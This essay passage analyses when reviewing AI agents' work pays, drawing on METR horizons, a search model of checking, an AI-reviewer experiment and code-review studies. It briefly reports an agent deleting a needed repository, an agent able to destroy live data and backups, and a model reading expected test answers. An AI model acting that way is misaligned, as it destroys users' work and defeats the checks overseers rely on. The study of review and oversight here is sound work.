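METR's best known measure gives a rough idea of p. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks the model completes four times in five, so one task in five fails at that length. With p at 20%, a perfect review pays once an escaped error costs more than five times as much as the review. At other success rates, the escape cost has to exceed these multiples of the review cost:

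| Share of tasks completed | Perfect review | Reviewer finds 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 7.1 |
| 95% | 20 | 29 |
| 99% | 100 | 143 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,429 |

METR's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. It had reached about four hours by early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Suppose that reviewing the result of a four-hour programming task takes 20 minutes and costs $20. If 20% of results contain an error, a perfect review saves money on average when an escaped error costs more than $100. Redoing the task by hand would cost $240, so most escaped errors would be expensive enough to justify the review.

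METR has since added longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, which would mean the model fails half of such tasks. Perfect review would then be worthwhile once an error costs twice as much as the review.

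The chart is a poor guide to the error rate in a particular office, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times faster.

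OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every failure counts as an error, the error rates are 54% and 65%. At these rates, review would be worthwhile even if an error that got through cost only about twice as much as a perfect review.

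METR's horizons are also uncertain for its own tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its tests had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined how the results depend on METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon could be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. The trend is more reliable, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

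The error rate p also does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Dividing a half-hour job into ten three-minute ones might therefore barely lower each piece's error rate, and it would give the reviewer ten outputs to read.

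A failed task also isn't always an error that somebody acts on. If the agent reports that it is stuck, or its program crashes at once, people will notice without a reviewer. When applying the rule, the manager should therefore count only wrong outputs that look finished. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work OpenAI's agents had apparently completed could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

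### When a rare error decides

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to write price quotations. Reviewing one costs $15, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors. An ordinary error, such as a wrong delivery date, costs $300 if it reaches the customer. The break-even error rate is $15/(0.7 × $300), or 7.1%. If 3% of the quotations contain such an error, each review prevents an average of $6.30 in losses, which is less than it costs, so the manager should stop reviewing.

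Now add a separate error that happens once in 1,000 quotations. The agent leaves a zero off the price of a large order, and the customer holds the firm to it, at a cost of $50,000. The reviewer is equally likely to see this error. For 1,000 quotations, the average costs are:

| | No review | Review all |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | $0 | $15,000 |
| Ordinary errors that escape | $9,000 | $2,700 |
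| Total without the rare error | $9,000 | $17,700 |
| Rare errors that escape | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Total with the rare error | $59,000 | $32,700 |

Review now saves $26.30 a quotation. The rare error accounts for $35 of the $41.30 in losses that each review prevents, so review would still pay if the agent stopped making ordinary errors. The rare error raises the overall error rate only from 3% to 3.1%, and a manager who multiplied that rate by $300 would wrongly decide against review.

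The decision depends on whether the chance of the rare error is above about one in 4,000, the rate at which the two policies cost the same. She can't easily learn this from experience. If the chance is one in 1,000, she still has a 37% chance of seeing no such error in her first 1,000 quotations. In that case, she would find about 30 small mistakes, conclude that the agent's errors cost little, and stop the reviews.

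Her reviewers only need to catch more than 17% of the expensive errors for full review to save more than it costs. But they have to keep looking for errors they almost never find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for people who mean to be careful. It also describes research in which people checked an AI system's output more thoroughly when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

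That suggests a cheaper policy for the wholesaler, in which the reviewer spends one minute on each quotation and checks only whether the total price is plausible. This costs $1, and if it catches 70% of the expensive errors, it saves $34 a quotation, more than the full review does. Reading the rest of the quotation would prevent another $6.30 of losses but cost about $14, so she should skip it. The manager can apply the rule separately to each kind of check, as Deming applied it to each kind of part.

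### When the reviewer can choose how long to look

The calculation treats a review as a fixed step, but a reviewer can spend two minutes or an hour reading a draft. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), by Solomon Shalom Lijo, an independent researcher who also works on AI software, models this choice. The title refers to an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once and lost more time bandaging his throat than he saved.

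In Lijo's model, a worker receives a draft that contains an error with probability p. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average. The chance of having found it after V minutes of checking is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

An error costs R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and c minutes if it escapes, so c is the escape cost measured in time. Her expected cost for checking, repairs and escaped errors is

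V + p × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

At the start, each minute of checking finds an error with probability of about p/κ, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if p is above a threshold:

p₀ = κ/(c − R)

Each further minute is less useful, because if there were an error she would probably have found it already. She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later. That point comes after

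V = κ × ln(p/p₀)

minutes. With Lijo's figures, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, or ten hours of work to undo an escaped error. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%, and the worker should check as follows:

| Error rate | Minutes of checking | Share of errors found | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
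| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |

As long as the agent's error rate is above the 0.85% threshold, a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate. The worker checks less as the agent improves, so the same share of drafts goes out with an error, as the last column shows. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 3% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, as does any other tenfold reduction that stays above the threshold.

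Fewer errors escape review when drafts are easier to check. If the agent put the source beside each figure and this halved κ, the threshold and the share of drafts with an escaped error would both fall to 0.42%.

Lijo credits the mathematics to Bernard Koopman, who worked out in the 1940s and 1950s how to distribute effort in a search. The model assumes at most one error in a draft and no false alarms. With other detection curves, the escape rate is not exactly constant. If the worker stops as soon as she finds an error, the escape rate falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as p rises from 2% to 30%. So a manager can't expect the escape rate to stay exactly constant, but she has good reason to doubt that a better agent will automatically reduce the errors that reach her customers.

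### The cost of trusting an agent too much

A worker who believes the agent errs less often than it does will check too little. If she thinks the error rate is p/m when it is really p, and still checks a little, she lets through m times as many errors and loses on average

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes a draft, counting the later cost of those errors. Suppose the true rate is 30% and she believes it is 3%. She checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of her drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Since she also has fewer errors to repair, she appears to save about 12 minutes a draft. The extra errors cost about 46 minutes later, so the firm loses 33.5 minutes.

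A manager who overestimates the agent's error rate tenfold spends only 7 minutes per draft on unnecessary checking. A manager who is unsure of the rate should therefore guess high.

An office that measures only working time will see the time an AI tool saves but miss the time lost to extra errors. Lijo proposes dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors the tool lets through, which gives the longest that undoing an error can take before the tool stops saving time overall. He applies this to an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got the right answer. The tool saved 11.5 minutes and added 0.245 wrong answers per task, so it saved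 time overall only if undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Lijo accepts that the data can't show whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much or checked little because a mistake in an experiment had few consequences for them.

Checking also limits how much time an agent can save. GDPval is a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to compare AI models with human experts. OpenAI's announcement put the models at roughly 100 times the speed of experts, but that counts only the time the model takes. By Lijo's account of the figures, an expert needs 404 minutes for a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one, while GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If people review every draft, the speedup can't exceed

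404/(4.5 + 109) = 3.6

even if every draft is perfect. If the expert has to redo the 61% of drafts that graders didn't prefer to an expert's own work, it falls to 1.12. The bound uses the graders' time as a stand-in for review time, and an ordinary reviewer might be quicker. But it shows why a firm that reviews everything gains little from an agent that writes faster.

The 109 minutes also give a rough estimate of k1 for substantial work. At $60 an hour, the review costs $109. With an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 70%, the review saves money only if an escaped error costs more than about $1,560.

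Lijo's other reanalysis suggests that a manager can learn little about individual tasks from an average. METR had timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% or 24% slower, depending on the kind of average, but the same data are consistent with the tools having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### How many clean audits it takes to stop

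A manager should stop reviewing only when she has good evidence that p is below the threshold. Suppose she audits n randomly chosen outputs carefully and finds no errors. If the true rate were exactly at the threshold, p₀, the chance of this would be (1 − p₀)ⁿ. She can be 95% confident that the rate is lower once that chance is below 5%, which takes about

n = 3/p₀

clean audits. Lijo's threshold of 0.85% needs 352. For ordinary errors in the wholesaler's quotations, with a threshold of 7.1%, about 42 are enough. To show that the $50,000 error is rarer than one in 4,000, the manager would need about 12,000, at a cost of $180,000 if each takes as long as a normal review.

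Even if the true error rate is 3%, which is low enough to stop, all 42 audits would be clean only 28% of the time. If one audit finds an error, the manager can still stop after about 4.7/p₀ audits in total, or 66, if the rest are clean. If her auditors find only 70% of errors, she has to divide the number of audits by 0.7, so 42 becomes 60.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of his model on AI reviewers in 540 separate sessions, because many firms already let one AI system check another's work. The drafts were one-page briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. He took the correct figures from company reports published after the developer had collected the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Each draft was either correct or had one planted error among its nine figures, such as a number with two digits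 swapped or a number from another company.

The reviewer, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as ten hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, and it broke even with no check at an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%.

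When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer caught a disproportionate share with the first lookup because it checked suspicious figures first.

In the next part, he told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. In 96% of 120 reviews, it checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always checked everything. This matches the all-or-none rule almost exactly, although a partial check would have lost slightly less time near break-even. At 5%, a single lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves about 20 minutes of expected losses, compared with 27 minutes for a full check and 30 for none.

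Lijo then used a set of drafts, 30% of which contained an error. A reviewer that knew the true rate let no errors through in 40 drafts. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time estimates in its instructions, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes per draft later. The reviewer had not become worse at judging what it saw, since across all versions of this test it corrected the error every time it looked up a line that revealed one.

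Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still contained an error. A firm that uses AI reviewers should therefore be careful what it tells them about the agent's record.

Lijo also wanted to study errors the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made by itself, but it made none in 140 briefs. By his audit rule, about 67 clean briefs are enough to show that the error rate is below 4.5%, so the firm in his example could have stopped reviewing. On 20 sets of company accounts, having Haiku draft the brief and Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write it alone.

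The experiment is good evidence that this reviewer responds strongly to a stated error rate, and weaker evidence about anything else. One author ran it on one reviewer model, with planted errors that may be easier to find than real ones. The reviewer's instructions included the costs, so its all-or-nothing choices may show only that it can do the arithmetic. Human reviewers seldom have such figures, and Lijo collected no data on people. He also couldn't test his claim that the share of drafts with an escaped error stays constant above the threshold, because nine lookups found every error.

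### Where agents break the assumptions

The all-or-none rule and the audit rule both need a stable error rate, but a vendor can change the model behind an agent at any time. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October, so their failure rate fell from 77% to 54%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of this change may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. An office's error rate can also change without a model update if early successes encourage staff to give the agent harder work.

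Updates can also make an agent worse at some things. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi found it intelligent but thought it had become less useful in many ways. That is one user's opinion, but a manager can't assume that p will only fall.

An office that audits ten outputs a week would need about 35 weeks to collect the 352 clean audits in Lijo's example, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) proposes that experts check a random sample of the results that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A small office with a low threshold may therefore never finish its audits, and the manager has to keep reviewing or accept a weaker guarantee.

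Errors also cluster by type of task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested four models on office work for regulated firms. One model had an error rate of 7.3% overall but 68% on reconciliation, which meant deciding whether a statement agreed with other records and giving the size of any discrepancy. A manager with costs similar to the wholesaler's should review all of that model's reconciliations and perhaps little else. She couldn't tell this from the overall rate, which is almost exactly the wholesaler's break-even rate for ordinary errors, where it hardly matters whether she reviews the work. OpenAI's agents also varied widely, from a 79% success rate at monitoring the training of models to 25% at writing the code that runs the models.

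Clean audits of one kind of task are therefore weak evidence about another. Outputs of the same kind may not be independent either. If an agent misreads a customer's discount, it may repeat the mistake in every quotation for that customer, and 42 clean quotations for other customers would not reveal it. A few early checks on each new customer's quotations could tell the manager a lot about the rest of that customer's quotations, as with batches that differ by more than chance.

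Finally, an agent may act before anyone has checked its work. A telephone stays on a shelf until an inspector has tested it, but an agent with access to the firm's email can send a quotation as soon as it is written. A later review can still find the error, but the saving is only k2 − c, where c is now the cost of correcting the error afterwards. Suppose the wholesaler can recover only $5,000 of the $50,000 once the customer has accepted the wrong price. Reviewing after the quotation goes out then prevents 0.7 × 0.1% × $5,000, or $3.50, of losses from the rare error. Even if the reviewer can still correct every ordinary error she finds at no cost, the review prevents $9.80 of losses in total but costs $15.

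The same 15-minute reading saves $26.30 per quotation if it happens before the agent sends the quotation, and loses $5.20 if it happens afterwards. When the agent deletes files that have no backup, or makes a payment that the bank can't reverse, c is about as large as k2, so a later review can't save money at any error rate, except by helping to prevent the next mistake. The manager has to either make the agent wait for a person to check such actions first or remove its ability to take them.

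## Reviewing every agent output in practice, and the alternatives

A firm that requires a person to review every output can use its agents only as fast as its reviewers can read. Software companies were among the first to reach this limit. Their programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, sets of edits that a colleague can review before merging them into the shared code. The hosting site records who approved and commented on each one, so researchers can study how review changed once agents were writing much of the code.

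### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Engineers had no spending limit on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

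Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of the increase, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and because two alternative methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the usual level.

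The company had also grown, so its total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5. The table gives approximate figures for every 100 pull requests at the start, calculated from the shares that He and colleagues report.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
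| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before. Almost all the extra work went through with an approval and no comments, or with no human review. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewer had checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read the code, and the company's quality figures did not get worse. Developers reverted no larger a share of merged changes than before. After merging an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But these figures leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet, and people who read less code will probably notice fewer faults. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out a slower decline.

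Open-source projects vary more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects at 224 organizations. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users probably account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their work was already reviewed less than most.

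*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Some maintainers may have looked at the changes without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the comments that were left.

### More code than releases

If people can't keep up with the code, some of it should pile up before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public records with data on AI use from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

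Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of edits) and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly.

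Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI's output substitutes for the human effort that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is of little use without extra human work. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

(½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H the human effort spent on it afterwards, both starting at 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

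The human effort includes testing, planning and deciding what to release as well as review, so the study doesn't show that firms would release much more if they stopped reviewing. The researchers also had no direct measure of software quality. They found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used them.

### How full review becomes shallow review

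Many teams set their code hosting site to block a merge until a colleague clicks "approve". This guarantees the click, but how long the colleague spends reading the change depends on how much else they have to approve.

The median pull request at He and colleagues' company also grew, from 35 lines to 61. At 125 lines an hour, the pace that worked best in IBM's code inspections, reading one developer's monthly output would have taken about 6 hours in early 2025 and almost 22 hours in April 2026, assuming every pull request was of median size. A reviewer who still had only six hours would have to read more than three times as fast. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) say the result is fatigue and reviews that are shallow or skipped.

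Faster reading lowers the detection rate, s. Suppose a reviewer has 200 minutes a day for 10 changes, and the number of changes doubles. She can read them all in half the time each, or read only half of them properly. With the detection curve from Lijo's model and an average of 10 minutes to find an error, the shares of all errors she would find are:

| | Checking starts at once | First 8 minutes go on understanding the change |
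|---|---|---|
| 10 changes, 20 minutes each | 86% | 70% |
| 20 changes, 10 minutes each | 63% | 18% |
| 20 changes, 10 of them read for 20 minutes | 43% | 35% |

If she can start finding errors immediately, she should spread her time over all the changes, because the first minutes on each are the most productive. If she first has to work out what a change does, she finds about twice as many errors by reading half the changes as by reading them all. The second column is probably closer to code review, since Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding the change was the main difficulty for Microsoft's reviewers.

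Even in the first column, doubling the changes raises the number of escaped errors more than fivefold, because there are twice as many errors and the reviewer misses a larger share of them. A manager who measured s when reviewers had 20 minutes would not see this in her records, which still show that a person approved every change. She could plant a few known errors to measure s again, then remove them before release. A reviewer who approves changes without reading them catches no errors, so the review isn't worthwhile at any error rate.

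### What the worker and the firm want checked

Reviewers may also skim because checking takes their own effort, while the firm bears most of the harm from an error they miss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI system, and she decides how hard to check the output. If she finds an error, she redoes the task.

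In their illustrative figures, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. In arbitrary units, a success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the firm, and a failure costs them 6 and 12. The firm bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. If doing the task herself costs her 2.5 in effort, the average results are:

| What the worker does | Value to her | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 2.0 | 6.8 |
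| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks as hard as she can, but finds only 17% of errors | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegates and checks as much as suits her, and finds 58% of errors | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The worker in the last row is good at checking. She checks without being told to, and she and the firm both gain, although the firm would like her to check a little more. The worker in the third row is bad at checking, so it isn't worth her effort. She delegates and doesn't check, but the firm would be better off if she did the task by hand.

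With these figures, she does every task herself if the AI succeeds less than 57% of the time, and above that she switches abruptly to delegating everything unchecked. The firm gains from this only once the AI succeeds more than 72% of the time, so an AI that improves to between 57% and 72% leaves the firm worse off than no AI. As with the all-or-none rule, the switch is abrupt because the total changes in a straight line, here with the share of tasks she delegates. When Huang and colleagues assume that each additional bit of delegation burdens her more than the last, she delegates part of the work and the switch becomes gradual.

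The firm can narrow the gap by rewarding reviewers for checking, if it can tell whether they checked. An approval is easy to see but is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the work. A note of what the reviewer tested would be harder to fake.

This is a model, not a finding about real workers. Huang and colleagues show how to fit it using data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients. The clinician got 17 completely right alone. With the AI's help, the clinician got 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone got 14. Under the model, these results mean the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, but the drop from 17 to 15 could easily be chance.

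### Checks that cost almost nothing

A computer can test each change for a fraction of a cent. With k1 close to zero, the break-even error rate is also close to zero, so it makes sense to test every change.

The main cost of an automatic test is writing it. Suppose a programmer spends $600 worth of her time writing a test that costs one cent to run and always catches a certain kind of error. If the error occurs in one change in 200 and costs $300 when it escapes, the test saves an average of $1.49 per change and pays for itself after about 400 changes. Ten developers at the company's 2026 pace would submit that many in less than a month. Tests pay for themselves sooner when agents increase the number of changes, so agents strengthen the case for automatic tests, although they weaken the case for reading every line.

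Some firms rely on such checks completely. *Level Up!* quotes the instructions that one company, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Critics have questioned the quality of the public code produced this way. The success of this approach depends on whether the tests cover the faults that matter. A person should also keep the tests where the agent can't alter them or read the expected answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol read in METR's evaluation.

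### Checking at chosen steps

An agent may take 50 steps to finish a task, and it is possible to check some of them. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, compared several ways of choosing the steps. At each chosen step the agent proposed several actions, and an AI checker picked the best one. The table shows results for one model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems:

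| Steps checked | Share of steps | Problems solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While fixing the code | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While finishing up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking the closing phase led to more solved problems than periodic checks did and cost less, although it covered far fewer steps. The difference of eight problems in 500 may be luck, because Zou and colleagues ran each method only once and results varied by about 1.4 percentage points even with no checks. The cost figures also leave out the work of deciding which phase the agent is in. But the extra cost of checking every step is much too large to be luck, and those checks brought almost no benefit.

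Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when a check was needed. It chose about 3% of the steps and raised the share of problems solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, averaged over repeated runs, at 9% extra cost. The gain was similar with a second agent. In another test, they told the agent that a checker would choose among its proposals and asked it for varied ones. The agent then solved only about 70% of the problems. The researchers' explanation is that the demand for alternatives disrupted the agent's work, though the result also resembles Deming's complaint that people take less care when someone else will check.

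Early checks can still matter when one agent passes its work to another. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which each step may add an error or pass on one it received. If the chance of a new error is g and a check finds inherited errors with probability s, the share of faulty work in a long chain settles at

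g/(g + s − gs)

Suppose g is 5%. Without checks, 40% of the work is faulty after 10 steps, 64% is faulty after 20, and eventually all of it is. If each step's check catches half of the inherited errors, the faulty share never rises above 9.5%. If it catches 80%, the limit is 6.2%. Even perfect checks leave 5%, because they cover only the work each step receives, not the errors the last step adds. A long chain therefore needs some checks along the way and another at the end. Anand and Singh tested the formulas only in simulations, in which errors are either present or absent and agents fail independently.

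### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

A second AI system can read every change without tiring. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organizing checks for seven coding models. Left alone, the agents made a recognizable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited something.

The most cost-effective approach was a separate AI critic that started afresh, ran its own checks and sent its findings back to the agent. Depending on the design, it raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. It added at most 25% to the cost. Sending the agent back to check its own work when it tried to finish added 48% to 76%, usually for a smaller gain.

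But the critic may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose the agent leaves 100 errors, 60 of them because it misread the instructions the same way the critic would. If the critic finds 90% of the other 40, its detection rate is 36%. A second critic of the same kind would add very little, like a second IBM inspector looking for flaws that the first one couldn't see.

The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough test of whether models from the same family share blind spots. Their critic was a Qwen model, as were two of the seven coding models, so shared blind spots should have made it less helpful to those two. Averaged over the four critic designs, it improved the Qwen models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 2.6 points and the other models' by 6.5. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were 12.6 points for the Qwen models and 5.7 for the others. There is no consistent sign of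 a family effect, but the models differed in how much room they had to improve, and all seven could share blind spots with the critic. A proper test would count how often the coding model and the critic miss the same error.

A check can also fail because it depends on the same broken tool as the agent. In Anand and Singh's model, a manager chooses between a cheap test that depends on the agent's tool and a more expensive independent reviewer. Suppose one piece of work in ten contains an error. The test costs $1 and finds 80% of errors when the tool works but only 20% when it is broken. The reviewer costs $5 and finds 70% whether or not the tool is broken. If a missed error costs $100, the manager should switch to the reviewer only when she is more than 83% sure that the tool is broken. If a missed error costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 23%.

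AI review doesn't necessarily make reviewing easier for developers. In the survey for *Level Up!*, developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with the number of changes, and some worried about relying on it too much.

### Deciding what people should read

A firm with too few reviewers to check every change can have them review those whose failure would do the most harm, much as refineries choose which pressure vessels to inspect. For code, the files that a change touches are a useful guide to how harmful a failure would be. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking for each kind of fault with the simplest mechanism that can detect it, so that people only have to look for faults that nothing else would find.

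Without such a rule, reviewers can give their attention to the wrong changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that among people working with AI on open-source projects, contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Those contributors may have been making easier changes, but a newcomer working with an agent also may not notice that the agent has misunderstood the program.

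The review must also be able to stop the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject a change that still goes ahead, from a gate, which blocks the rejected change. It also advises firms to give agents more freedom one type of action at a time, so a year of safe documentation edits wouldn't qualify an agent for access to the customer database.

### Building quality in

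A firm can also prevent some of an agent's errors, starting with a clear task description. "Make the export faster" leaves the agent to guess what it may change. "Cut the export to under ten seconds without changing the file format" rules out one kind of change and sets a time limit that a test can check.

General instructions to be careful do less. Zhang and colleagues told agents at the start to run their work, inspect the result and fix any defects. When given as standing guidance, this instruction raised the share of tasks solved by 3.3 and 3.9 points on the two benchmarks, at little or no extra cost. When the same words were in the user's request, the share changed by +1.2 and −1.1 points. In one case, the instruction led an agent to delete a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a part that the task required, and the agent failed to rebuild it properly.

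Narrow permissions are more dependable, because an agent without permission to delete the repository can't do so however it interprets its instructions. This is the software version of the welding machine that could not run without a nut. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about a database incident in which one agent could reach both the live data and the backups. Even with a warning in the prompt, the agent would still have been able to destroy both.

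Reviewers' findings can also help prevent mistakes. Suppose reviewers keep correcting the same one, such as a price stored without its currency. Correcting it in each change is what Shingo calls judgement inspection. The team could instead add an instruction for the agent and, if the mistake doesn't become rarer, change the program to reject any price without a currency, so that nobody has to look for the mistake again. Someone has to read enough of the agent's work to notice the pattern, so a team that stops reading it altogether also loses its best source of improvements.

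### Who owns the work

A programmer who writes a change and the colleague who approves it both know the code and can answer for it. When an agent writes the change, the person who assigned the task and the reviewer may each rely on the other to read the code. *Level Up!* quotes some people who insist that humans "own the merge button", so whoever merges a change is responsible for it.

This gives every change an owner, but the owner may have had no real chance to judge it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would assign responsibility only to people who have control. An approver has control if she has time to read the change, can see the evidence and can reject the change without penalty. A reviewer who must approve twice as many changes in the same hours is closer to the Boeing inspector who signed for the door-plug job after checking only the signatures.

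People also review code to learn how it works. He and colleagues describe review as a way of passing on knowledge as well as finding defects, and cite research that AI-written code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership. The break-even rule leaves this benefit out. If u is the average value of what a reviewer learns, a review pays when

p × s × k2 + u > k1

Suppose a review costs $20. There is a 10% chance that the code will later need an urgent repair, and someone who already knows the code would save three hours, worth $180. The expected saving, u, is then $18, so the review breaks even if it prevents an average of $2 worth of errors. A review can therefore be worthwhile even when the agent makes very few mistakes.

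The size of u is uncertain. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain. Remembering the code saves a person less time if an agent can explain and repair it when needed. A reviewer who just clicks approve without comment learns nothing, so u is zero in that case.

A firm can get some of this understanding without having people approve every change. It could name an owner for each part of a program. The owner would read the design and a sample of the changes, and would have to be able to explain how that part works. Then, when a customer's payment goes missing, someone at the firm knows where in the program to look.
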